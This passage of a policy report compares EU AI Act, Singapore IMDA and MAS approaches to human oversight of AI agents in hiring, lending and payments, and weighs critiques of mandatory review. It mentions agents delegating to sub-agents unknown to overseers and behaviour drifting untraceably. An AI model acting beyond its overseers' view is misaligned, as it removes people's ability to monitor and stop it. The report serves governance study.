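The loan pipeline's weak point comes even earlier. If the agent misreads an income while collecting documents, the error carries through to the officer's signature, as with the misread invoice total. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. An officer who sees only the score can't check whether the data meets either requirement.

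### Sub-agents and an unfinished standard

The hiring agent might pass the CVs to a sub-agent from another company, and the recruiter would then be overseeing a system she may not know exists. Nannini and colleagues describe earlier legal scholarship which found that the AI Act rests on assumptions of discrete products, static risks and fixed roles, which hold less well when systems adapt and delegate. Even without sub-agents, the company that provides the underlying model and the company that provides the agent can each have their own set of duties.

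They advise first listing everything the agent does to the outside world, including its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the hiring agent, that list would have to include whatever the sub-agent can do, since a recruiter can't override a rejection she doesn't know about. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

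The 2026 amendments help somewhat. Anyone who supplies a tool or an AI system for use inside a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This doesn't apply to free, open-source tools unless they are general-purpose models, so a provider that builds in an open-source sub-agent has to work out for itself how an overseer can monitor and stop the sub-agent.

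General office agents raise another problem, because an employee can ask one to rank a folder of CVs. Under draft Commission guidance, described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the vendor of such an agent avoids the high-risk duties only if its documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. If an employer uses the agent for an excluded high-risk purpose anyway, the employer may legally become the provider, and the vendor doesn't have to hand over its documentation.

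Companies usually turn to technical standards for this kind of detail, since a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a working draft in early 2026 and hadn't reached public consultation. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues also found no guidance from the EU's AI Office specifically on agents. They cite the Future Society, a think tank, which predicts that the standards probably won't fully cover the risks agents pose.

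### Singapore's checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), non-binding guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), bases human oversight on the action an agent takes instead of the field it works in. It recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", which include high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and irreversible ones, such as deleting data, sending messages and making payments. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for instance by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain amount.

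| Step | EU law | IMDA's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Usually not high-risk | Checkpoint, because a payment is irreversible |
| Rank job applicants | High-risk, and possibly an automated decision | Reversible, but a person should check if the stakes are high |
| Send rejection emails | Part of a high-risk system | Checkpoint, because a message is irreversible |

IMDA's approach is easier to turn into a pipeline, because a designer can go through the agent's actions and mark the ones that need approval. It protects the 150 people the agent drops less well, because leaving a name off a list isn't irreversible. IMDA does include a recruitment case about X0PA, a company that sells hiring agents. X0PA keeps a person at shortlisting as well as final selection, and trains recruiters to look out for unusual careers that its agents misread. In the example with 200 applicants,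 a checkpoint at shortlisting would help only if the recruiter could see who had been left out.

The framework addresses whether the review works in more detail than the AI Act does. It recommends short approval requests instead of long logs, written reasons for high-risk decisions, and blocking the action if the approver can't be reached. Like the report for the Australian government, it also recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, which can give an early warning of rubber-stamping.

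The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for banks and insurers in October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, and that controls such as human oversight should be proportionate to the risk. An institution has to consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy it gives the system, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Credit decisions call for stricter controls than proofreading emails, for which basic rules are enough.

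MAS plans to consult on further guidance for agents in 2027. It has already published SAFR, a framework developed with the industry for checking an agent's actions before they happen. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the actions SAFR covers, with human review as one possible response. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR isn't regulatory guidance and creates no supervisory expectations, so banks aren't required to follow it.

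### Does mandatory oversight help?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) is the best-known criticism of rules like Article 14. Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the rules do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseers. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before using it.

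A legal requirement for a human reviewer guarantees very little by itself, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims there is no evidence that human oversight works. That claim is too strong, given the extra cancers that senior readers found in Scotland.

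Article 22 can even encourage companies to add the token reviewer Green objects to. If a decision isn't "solely" automated, the prohibition doesn't apply and the applicant loses the specific right to contest it. Having someone sign off on the machine's output achieves this with little effort. The SCHUFA ruling weakens that incentive, but only where someone can show how strongly the signer relied on the machine.

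The strongest case for mandatory oversight doesn't depend on catching errors. Someone who has lost a loan or a job needs a person with the power to change the result, and someone who has to answer for it. OQ had neither while SCHUFA and the lender could each point to the other. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a human checkpoint isn't a sufficient control, but he accepts that one may be necessary for accountability even when the reviewer rarely intervenes. He objects to using checkpoints everywhere, and cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer service agent.

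Green would reply that a named person isn't much use if she can't judge the case, and that she may take the blame in place of the system's designers. The AI Act only partly addresses this objection. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act requires deployers to choose competent people and support them, but Articles 14 and 26 still don't specify what an overseer has to do before accepting a result.

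Green is more convincing about routine signatures, but the defenders are more convincing about appeals. A recruiter who signs 150 rejections has little reason to doubt any one of them. If an applicant writes that the agent missed five years of relevant work abroad, the recruiter has a specific claim to check and evidence the agent may not have had. A company with limited review time would probably help applicants more by telling them clearly how to appeal and assigning appeals to someone who didn't sign the original rejections.
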